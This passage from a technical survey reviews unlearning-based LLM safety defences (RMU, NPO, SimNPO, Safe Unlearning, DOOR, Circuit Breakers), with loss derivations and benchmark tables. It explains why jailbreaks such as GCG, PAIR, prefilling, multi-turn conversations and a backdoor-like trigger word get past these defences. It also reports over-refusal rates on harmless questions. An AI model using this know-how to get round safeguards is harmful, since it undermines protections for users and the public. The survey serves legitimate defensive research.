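| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

After unlearning, Zephyr and Yi did no better than guessing on virology questions, even though these were ordinary academic questions that a medical student might ask. Their computer security scores also fell, which matters because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Scores in college biology and computer science held up much better, so the damage was concentrated in subjects close to the forget set.

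The retain set contributed to this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on general biology and computing, but the method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. They thought similar texts might teach the model the unlearned material again, so they used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. Training on Wikitext penalised changes to the model's activations on general prose, but gave the model little information about how hazardous virology differs from introductory virology. By November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues were using the subject-specific texts in their own WMDP experiments.

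Better retain data may not be enough, because pushing activations towards one shared target also erases distinctions between them. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this by teaching a model with 1 billion parameters the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then having it unlearn the occupations of 256 of them. The retain set contained questions about majors, and half of the people in it were also in the forget set. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the same people's majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, where guessing would score 12.5%. A method that avoids collapsing the activations kept accuracy on majors at 97%, and trying other layers and settings for RMU did not close the gap.

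This test is demanding because the questions to forget and the questions to keep contain the same names. But Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect with real subjects. When they used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on the targeted law subjects and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep.

A single word from the forget set can make a model trained with RMU less accurate on an otherwise unrelated question. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. Accuracy was 19.0% below the original model's with RMU and 30.2% below with adaptive RMU. The researchers compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training associates words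 from the forget set with the random target, and those words can then disrupt the model wherever they appear. Larger values of c made the problem worse. Adding random noise to the reference activations in the retain term recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and four fifths for adaptive RMU.

### The original evidence for robustness

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still present inside the model using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information directly from activations. At every layer, they trained probes to pick the correct answer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the right answer internally but does not state it.

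The test cannot detect knowledge that a linear classifier cannot read, or knowledge in the weights that no longer reaches the activations. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance on WMDP-Cyber, so they did not consider RMU a protection for models with public weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes such recovery to RMU changing activations mostly along their main directions of variation, where further training can easily reverse the changes.

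The first test against jailbreaks was very small. Li and colleagues took one question from WMDP-Bio and one from WMDP-Cyber, reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and used GCG to optimise suffixes against both that model and the RMU version. GCG jailbroke the original model within 50 optimisation steps, while the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. The difference in effort is large, but two failed attacks give little information about the overall success rate. If GCG succeeded on 70% of such questions, it would still fail on two randomly chosen ones 9% of the time.

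Dang, Pham and colleagues suggest why GCG failed. GCG chooses which tokens to replace by using gradients to estimate how each change would affect the probability of the desired answer. If the activation at the chosen layer is close to c·u whatever the prompt, changing the prompt hardly affects the later layers, so the gradients are close to zero and give GCG almost nothing to guide its search. GCG is then unlikely to find a successful prompt, but one may still exist. An attacker who rewords the request by hand or spreads it over several turns of conversation does not need gradients.

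## NPO: lowering the probability of harmful answers (April 2024)

Unlike RMU, NPO works on a model's outputs, making each answer in the forget set less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Negative Preference Optimization* to remove private or copyrighted training data from a model. They wanted to replace gradient ascent, an older method that often ruined the model. Other researchers soon adapted NPO to defend against jailbreaks.

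### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities. Gradient ascent runs the process backwards and raises the prediction loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = mean_F log π(y|x)

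This loss has no lower bound. Each time an answer's probability falls a hundredfold, such as from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss falls by 4.6. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by lowering the probability of an answer that the model would already never give.

The updates to the weights also do not shrink as training continues. For a token with probability p, the slope of L_GA with respect to the token's score is 1 − p, the negative of the slope in refusal training. The updates are therefore small when p is near 1 and almost at full strength once the token has been unlearned and p is near 0. Because the same weights also produce harmless text, the continued updates damage the model's other abilities.

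Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget facts about fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, peaking at the sixth training update in the smallest task. Adding a retain loss did not prevent the decline. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but the right moment varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

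### From preference training to NPO

NPO comes from DPO, the method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let r be an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. An r of 0.01 means that training has made the answer a hundred times less probable. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) mean log σ(β log r_preferred − β log r_rejected)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. A forget set contains only answers to avoid, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the preferred answer. They also doubled the scale of the loss:

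L_NPO = −(2/β) mean_F log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) mean_F log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA with a weight on each example:

∇L_NPO = mean_F [ W ∇log π(y|x) ], where W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1.

| r | NPO weight W | Gradient ascent weight | NPO loss | Change in gradient ascent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 13.9 | 0 |
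| 0.01 | 0.77 | 1 | 9.8 | −4.6 |
| 10^−10 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.9 | −23.0 |
| 10^−30 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.02 | −69.1 |

NPO and gradient ascent initially give the gradient the same weight. As the answer becomes less probable, NPO reduces this weight, while gradient ascent keeps it the same. The constant β determines how soon the weight falls. At β = 1, it is already down to 0.02 when r is 0.01. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

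Because r applies to the whole answer, it reaches 10^−10 in a 100-token answer when the probability of each token falls by only about a fifth. It also reaches 10^−10 if the first token becomes ten billion times less probable and the rest stay the same. The loss is the same in both cases, so it does not require the model to change anything beyond the opening words.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, NPO moves a model away from the original much more slowly than gradient ascent does. Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. The proof assumes that there are at least as many features as forget examples and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other. The change in the model's scores on the forget set then grows in proportion to the number of training steps t under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to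 log t under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the change by 100 under gradient ascent and by roughly 2 under NPO, although NPO never stops moving the model. In a language model, examples overlap heavily and the scores are not simple weighted sums, so the theorem gives reason to expect a slower collapse but does not guarantee it.

### The TOFU experiments of 2024

To test unlearning, researchers need to know how a model would behave if it had never seen the forgotten data. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They use a second model, fine-tuned only on the other authors, as the standard.

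The benchmark's two main scores are model utility, which combines performance on questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts, and forget quality, which measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the standard one. For each question, researchers divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing these ratios between the two models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little, because a model never trained on an author would still make plausible guesses.

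None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective. NPO did much better on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. At 50%, this method reached only about 0.001 with its standard settings, but exceeded 0.05 after the researchers raised the weight on the retain loss to 5. With a weight of 12, it could forget 90% of the authors. Model utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

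A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the models. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves 40 questions, too few to reveal small differences, and some older methods also passed at that level. The results at 10% and above are better evidence for NPO.

The retain loss also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers. In the 10% task, forget quality rose as the retain weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as it increased to 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much like a model that was never trained on them.

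NPO changes the model more gently than gradient ascent, but it also removes the targeted data less strongly, according to *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025). The TOFU tests used ordinary questions, with no attempt to get around the unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues left tests with adversarial prompts to future work.

### SimNPO and the problem with the reference model

Three of NPO's four authors later co-wrote *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that distance from the reference model, which NPO relies on, is a poor measure of how much forgetting an answer still needs. An answer that the reference model has memorised and gives a high probability needs much more forgetting than one it already gives a very low probability, but NPO tries to reduce both probabilities by the same factor. In the 5% TOFU task, NPO's forget quality was close to zero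 on strongly memorised examples. It was also lower on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

The reference model also makes NPO's weight useless early in training. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so r and W are both 1 for every example. NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent, and Fan and colleagues found that the model lost much of its utility in the first few passes through the data.

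Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length |y|:

L_SimNPO = (2/β) mean_F log(1 + q^β), where q = π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

Here q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The weight on each example's gradient becomes

W′ = 2q^β / (1 + q^β) × 1/|y|

Suppose β = 1 and two answers have equal length, but one is memorised (q = 0.9) and the other has q = 0.1. NPO would start with a weight of 1 on both. SimNPO starts with 0.95/|y| on the memorised answer and 0.18/|y| on the other, so the answer that the model has more to forget gets about five times the weight. Dividing by |y| stops long answers from dominating just because they contain more tokens.

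On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and model utility from 0.57 to 0.58. The gain is small because both methods were far above the 0.05 mark. The difference was larger on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. After unlearning a set of books, the model scored 23.7 with NPO and 48.3 with SimNPO on questions about material it should keep, compared with 67.0 before unlearning. SimNPO was also more resistant to relearning. These tests measure the removal of text and facts, so they do not show whether SimNPO would be a better jailbreak defence. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still used both methods as baselines.

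### From forgetting facts to blocking jailbreaks

Like Zou and colleagues, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, reasoned that a defence should target harmful answers and not prompts. They call their method Safe Unlearning. Its loss has three terms:

L = α L_harm + γ L_refusal + L_retain

L_harm is the NPO loss up to a constant factor. L_refusal raises the probability of a written refusal to the same request, and L_retain raises the probability of good answers to harmless requests.

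The training data included only 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 1,000 harmless conversations. A version of Llama 3 without safety training wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The data included no jailbreak prompts. The researchers then attacked the models with 100 other HarmBench requests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the ASR on these new requests. AutoDAN is an automated attack that keeps its prompts readable. SFT is training on the refusals and harmless conversations alone.

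| Attack | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, Safe Unlearning | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 67% | 34% | 1% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 74.2% | 27.3% | 1.7% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 77% | 4% | 91% | 78% | 1% |
| GCG | 87% | 84% | 5% | 73% | 68% | 4% |
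| PAIR | 73% | 65% | 26% | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Prefilled answer | 92% | 85% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Refusal training alone barely helped against GCG or prefilling, whereas Safe Unlearning stopped nearly all attacks except PAIR. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, with an ASR of at most 5% for GCG and 0% for prefilling. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the undefended models on the harmless conversations for a fair comparison, which may have weakened those models' existing safety training and made the improvement look larger.

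The perplexity of harmful answers helps explain the difference. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. On harmful answers to the new requests, undefended Llama had a perplexity of 1.71. Safe Unlearning raised this to 589,000, while SFT raised it only to 1.74, so the SFT model could still write the answers easily.

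Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread to new requests a ripple effect. They found that the activations of harmful answers cluster separately from those of harmless answers, and that harmful answers share many phrases and steps. In one harmful answer that was not in the training data, the probability of a stock opening such as "Here are some ways" fell from 0.23 to almost zero, but in a harmless answer about business etiquette, the probability of "Here" stayed at 0.93.

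Experiments with DPO support the idea that robustness depends on how far the probability of harmful answers falls. With a large β, Llama's perplexity on the new harmful answers was 2.2, and the ASR reached 48% under PAIR. With a small β, perplexity was 855,000, and the ASR did not exceed 14% for any attack. But the stronger suppression also made Llama refuse more harmless questions. It refused 35.6% of 250 harmless XSTest questions with the small β and 8.8% with the large one.

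Safe Unlearning did less well in later tests. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) attacked models with prompts from six jailbreak methods. Safe Unlearning reduced the ASR from 21.2% to 13.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 16.4% to 15.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a model trained with a different unlearning method, they found that successful jailbreaks relied on middle-layer weights that overlapped little with those used by direct harmful requests. Training only on direct requests may therefore leave other routes to the same answer open.

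*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines NPO with a stronger form of refusal training. The combined method, DOOR, trains the model to refuse even after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The closest comparison to DOOR is the same refusal training without NPO.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Original model | Refusal training only | DOOR |
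|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| GCG | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% |

The refusal training provided most of the protection against prefilling, and NPO added a few percentage points against GCG and AutoDAN. Neither helped much against multi-turn conversations, possibly because the training data contained none.

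Zhao and colleagues also found that NPO alone mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, the same shallow pattern that Qi and colleagues had seen in ordinary safety training. This may be because W shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With the β of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used, W falls to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less probable. Changing the opening token alone could achieve that, and the later tokens would then be trained only weakly. Safe Unlearning's 0% ASR against prefilling shows that a loss of this kind can also affect later tokens in some settings.

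These settings can be hard to find. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which studied Google's Gemma and Gemini models, tried NPO as a baseline because it had done well in the comparison by Yousefpour and colleagues. Despite much tuning, the researchers could not get it to work well on their benchmarks, so they left it out of their results.

### What the loss leaves unspecified

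Unlike DPO, NPO gives the model only answers to avoid, without a better one to prefer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that the loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. A refusal, a wrong answer and a string of random characters all satisfy it equally well. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the refusal term from Safe Unlearning, both models answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense such as "useruseruser". This is useless to an attacker, but it also gives an ordinary user no explanation.

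The loss also does not define the boundary between harmful requests and similar harmless ones. Under Safe Unlearning, the share of XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, compared with 5.2% under Circuit Breakers in the same experiment. Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 7.2% under Safe Unlearning. Both models kept the underlying harmless knowledge. On 100 ordinary questions about related subjects, such as the legal uses of a VPN, Llama gave useful answers 97% of the time and Mistral 99%. Llama seems to have refused questions because they sounded dangerous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect that adding such questions to the training data, as Zou and colleagues did, would reduce the problem.

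Some harmful requests are also unlike the examples in the forget set. PAIR often succeeded with requests for persuasive articles, such as one denying the scale of a genocide. A model can argue for a falsehood in many ways, so suppressing a few examples leaves most of the others available, whereas instructions for building a weapon tend to contain the same steps however the model words them. Safe Unlearning also struggled with biased judgements and with requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's intention.

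The retain term limits damage to the model's general abilities, but its effect can be hard to see on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU. Without this term, Llama-3.1-8B trained with Safe Unlearning scored 3.23 instead of 6.78 on MT-Bench, while its MMLU accuracy was only about one point lower. In other experiments, NPO lowered MMLU accuracy too. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.7% after NPO, to 49.5% after SimNPO and to 57.5% after RMU.

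In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat two omissions as the main faults of this family of methods: they don't specify what the model should say instead or where the unlearning should stop. They used NPO to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B and had a language model grade the results from 0 to 10. The unlearned model scored 0 for properly refusing biology questions, and its readability on general questions fell from 5.53 to 1.71. It answered one biology question with an endless run of meaningless characters. When they asked the same question in Spanish, it replied in fluent English with an irrelevant story about a patient. They interpret this as a sign that the knowledge had survived, but it shows only that the garbling did not carry over to Spanish.

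Their solution is to train the model on replacement answers that contain a written analysis of why the question falls within the forbidden subject, followed by a refusal. Training on refusals without the analysis raised the average unlearning score from 7.01 to 8.99 but lowered the average score on general questions from 4.19 to 2.87, because the model learned to refuse without learning which questions to refuse.

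## Circuit Breakers: turning harmful representations away from their original direction (June 2024)

Zou and colleagues designed Circuit Breakers from the start to defend against jailbreaks, which was not the original purpose of RMU or NPO. The team, from Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, describes the method as an extension of RMU.

Attackers can write endless prompts, but the set of harmful answers they seek is more limited. A model cannot write working instructions for a weapon without representing their content internally. Zou and colleagues argue that this internal state is the same whichever prompt led to it. If they are right, disrupting the state would stop even attacks nobody has invented yet, and developers would only need training examples covering the kinds of harmful answer.

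The argument also relies on models writing one token at a time. An attacker can often get past ordinary refusal training by controlling just the first few words. If the harmful state itself disrupts the model, the attacker has to avoid the disruption at every token until the answer is complete.

Circuit breaking is a general term for techniques that monitor or change the activations behind harmful answers. Representation Rerouting (RR) is the specific loss that Zou and colleagues recommend, and results for "Circuit Breakers" usually come from a model trained with RR. Cygnet is a Gray Swan model that combines circuit breaking with other ways of controlling representations, so its scores do not measure the effect of RR alone.

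### The RR loss

For each token, RR compares h, the activation in the model being trained, with h₀, the activation in the frozen reference model:

L_forget = mean_F max(0, cos(h, h₀))

L_retain = mean_R ‖h − h₀‖

The forget term is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text, with negative values counted as zero. The retain term is the Euclidean distance between them on harmless text.

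In the earlier example, a token from a hazardous text had the activation (3, 4). The table shows its forget loss after various changes.

| New activation | Angle from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity | RR forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 53° | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 180° | −1 | 0 |

If the original activation is (3, 4), doubling its length leaves the loss at 1. The loss is zero at (4, −3) and (40, −30), which are both perpendicular to the original, and at (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. RR therefore requires the new activation to be at least 90° from the original but does not constrain its length.

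RMU specifies both the direction and the length of the new activation. Its forget loss reaches zero only at the target, which was (16, 12) in the earlier example. The target has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original activation, (3, 4), so an activation at the target would have an RR loss of 0.96. This conflict is unlikely in a real model because, in thousands of dimensions, a random target is usually nearly perpendicular to the original activation.

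RR also turns each harmful token's activation away from its own original direction, rather than pushing them all towards one point. Shkabrii and colleagues blamed that shared target for RMU's damage to related knowledge. RR's loss cannot fall below zero, so training stops pushing an activation once it has turned far enough, whereas gradient ascent had no such stopping point.

The loss does not specify where the activation should go. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to any given vector, and any of them satisfies the RR loss. Zou and colleagues mention steering towards a refusal or towards the token that ends an answer, but leave both to future work. Without such a target, a model that has started a harmful answer typically begins to produce meaningless text.

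### How training proceeds

The weights on the two terms change during training. At step t of T, they are

forget weight = α(1 − t/2T), retain weight = αt/2T

For Llama 3 8B, α is 10 and T is 150. The weight on the forget term starts at 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain term rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training therefore turns harmful activations away with little penalty for changing harmless ones, and that penalty grows as training continues.

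Zou and colleagues apply the forget term at layers 10 and 20, to the tokens of both the request and the answer. They add LoRA adapters to every linear module in layers 0 to 20, which they found more stable than adjusting the weights directly. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the last 11 are unchanged. These layers then receive activations unlike those they were trained on, which probably explains much of the disruption.

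Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original, whereas using a separate model to check every answer would add compute.

After training, Zou and colleagues started Llama 3's reply with the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. At layer 5 the activations barely differed. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity fell sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening. The trained model's activations often had much larger norms too, although the loss does not reward this.

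On Mistral 7B, disguising one key word in the supplied text delayed the effect until the model was writing. The cosine similarity then fell only slightly, while the norm of the activations in later layers grew much larger. Zou and colleagues say such delays are common under attack. The model begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before revealing anything useful. A compliant opening is therefore a poor sign that a jailbreak has succeeded.

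### The training data

A language model without safety training wrote the circuit breaker set, which contains short harmful requests and answers from many categories. Zou and colleagues removed examples whose BLEU score against any standard HarmBench behaviour exceeded 0.3, to keep test questions out of the set. BLEU measures shared sequences of words, so this filter catches near-copies but can miss reworded versions of the same request.

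The retain set contains ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Because the model trains on XSTest, a low refusal rate on that test is weak evidence that it will answer new questions of the same kind.

Llama 3 needed further changes to the training data because it already refused most harmful requests. When a model like this reads a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, its activations may partly reflect the refusal it would normally give. Training on those activations could disrupt the refusal and miss the activations that appear after an attack has bypassed it. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful request from training examples and kept the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's normal refusals.

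The Circuit Breakers paper tested these choices by leaving each one out and averaging the attack success rate over six attacks. The average was 2.5% with the full method, 5.8% without the answer-only examples, and 0.6% without the refusals in the retain set. Leaving out the refusals also reduced the model's general ability.

### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HarmBench requests. They judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier and checked its verdicts by hand. In the table, TAP-T reuses prompts that TAP produced against another model, and the multilingual attack translates the request into six languages.

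| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, RR | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Multilingual | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
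| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Attack on activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

RR reduced the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. The prefilling results stand out because prefilling easily defeats ordinary refusal training. R2D2, an adversarially trained model also based on Mistral 7B, did slightly better than RR against GCG, which it was trained against, but its average attack success rate was 31.7%.

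The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On the original Llama 3, three attacks that need more than ordinary access (prefilling, embedding and activation attacks) account for two thirds of the summed success rates, and RR reduced all three by about 90% or more. RR reduced PAIR's success rate by only 60% on Llama 3 and 66% on Mistral, where almost a quarter of requests still succeeded. PAIR resembles a persistent human attacker more closely than the other black-box attacks in the table because it is the only one that revises its prompts in response to the defended model's answers.

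Circuit Breakers reduced general ability only slightly. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00, while R2D2 scored 6.00. Mistral's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change, and Llama 3's fell by half a point. The largest drop was about two points, on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

Refusals of harmless requests increased more noticeably. Zou and colleagues tested 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and, for the RR models, also for text with abnormal perplexity. RR raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%. RR's refusal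 rates therefore looked low by 2024 standards, even though Llama 3's had almost tripled.

### Comparing RR with other losses

Zou and colleagues also trained both models with random targets in place of the cosine loss. One version used RMU's fixed random vector, and another drew a new random vector with positive entries at every step. The ASRs below are averages over the same six attacks as in the data experiments, so they can't be compared with the averages over ten attacks.

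| Loss | Llama 3 8B, ASR | Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, ASR | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |
| RMU's fixed vector | Training failed | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New positive vector each step | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | Below 7.5 |

The RMU loss failed to converge on Llama 3. On Mistral, it gave a lower ASR than RR but reduced the MT-Bench score by 0.4 points. The evidence therefore supports RR as a method that works on both models with little tuning and does less damage, but not as one that always blocks more attacks.

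RMU's failure on Llama 3 may also be due more to the settings than to the method. Zou and colleagues note that RMU needs extensive tuning of the target's length. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues searched over several settings and successfully applied RMU to the same Llama 3 model, which lost hazardous biology knowledge and kept its general abilities. They were removing knowledge, not blocking harmful requests, but the result shows that RMU can converge on Llama 3.

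Another version, which used random vectors centered on zero, failed to train on Llama 3. A likely reason is that such vectors cancel out over many steps, so training doesn't push the activations in a consistent direction. Vectors with only positive entries all point in broadly similar directions, so using a new one at each step still pushes the activations the same way.

### Which kinds of harm it covers

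RR depends on examples of particular harms, though it does not train on particular attacks. To measure this dependence, Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six.

Llama 3 models were best protected in the harm category they were trained on. Their protection in other categories depended largely on how close those were to the training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category. These results fit the original argument, which requires training data that covers the harmful answers, but they also show that this coverage takes work. A harm left out of the circuit breaker set may get little protection, at least on some models.

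### Images and agents

Attackers can also hide an instruction in an image by making small changes to its pixels. Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that reads images and text, and tested it on 133 harmful pairs of images and prompts. For comparison, they gave the original model a written instruction to refuse harmful questions.

The Circuit Breakers paper introduces a test for agents, which are models that act by calling software functions. The test consists of 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. In the attacked version, the tester forces the model to begin its reply with the name of a function, which works much like prefilling. The table shows how often each model complied.

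| Test | Original model | With safety instruction | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Images, optimised pixels | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Agent, direct request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Agent, forced function call | 82% | 78% | 14% |

The safety instruction helped against plain harmful requests but barely helped under attack, whereas RR worked in both cases. With RR, scores on image understanding and ordinary function calling stayed within about a point of the original model's.

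Zou and colleagues added harmful image examples and harmful function calls to the training data, so these results show that developers can use the same loss in new settings if they collect suitable examples. The results leave open whether protection learned from text carries over to images or actions. The remaining 14% matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a completed action may do irreversible harm.

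### How far the attacks were unseen

Zou and colleagues say that RR generalises to unseen attacks, and in one important sense it does. The model resisted GCG suffixes, PAIR prompts and optimised embeddings far better than before, although the training data contained none of them.

The claim is weakened slightly because Zou and colleagues chose the settings using static attacks (prompts prepared in advance and not optimised against the model under test) from HarmBench's validation set. *HarmBench* sets aside 100 behaviours for validation and forbids tuning on the other 410, so the harmful requests in the final test were new. But some of the attack methods in that test may have been used to choose the settings. The prefilling, embedding and activation attacks that Zou and colleagues added are cleaner evidence, and RR did well against all three.

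None of the ten attacks targeted weaknesses specific to RR. GCG and the embedding attack optimized only for a compliant opening, which a model trained with RR may write before its output becomes incoherent. An attacker who knew about RR would optimize for the whole answer.

Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined why this limit matters. They trained a small classifier on the RR model's layer-20 activations to distinguish tokens in the circuit breaker set from tokens in the retain set. It correctly classified 99.9% of held-out tokens from single-turn examples.

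They then took harmful answers from five multi-turn conversations that had got past RR. They kept each final answer the same but varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw with it. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp fall in the share of tokens that the classifier labelled harmful. With the whole conversation included, the answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations shifted back towards those of the harmful examples.

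This is evidence against the central assumption behind Circuit Breakers, because the same harmful words produced different internal states in different contexts. Putting the entire conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results, so the effect seems to come from the gradual build-up of harmless-looking context rather than the division into turns.

The study is small, and Bullwinkel and colleagues chose conversations in which the jailbreak had already succeeded, so they cannot show how often this happens. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so some of the shift may reflect longer context rather than apparent harmlessness. Chua and colleagues found that requests disguised as code produce activations in a separate region. Together, the two results still suggest that the harmful states are more varied than Zou and colleagues assumed.

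### Cygnet

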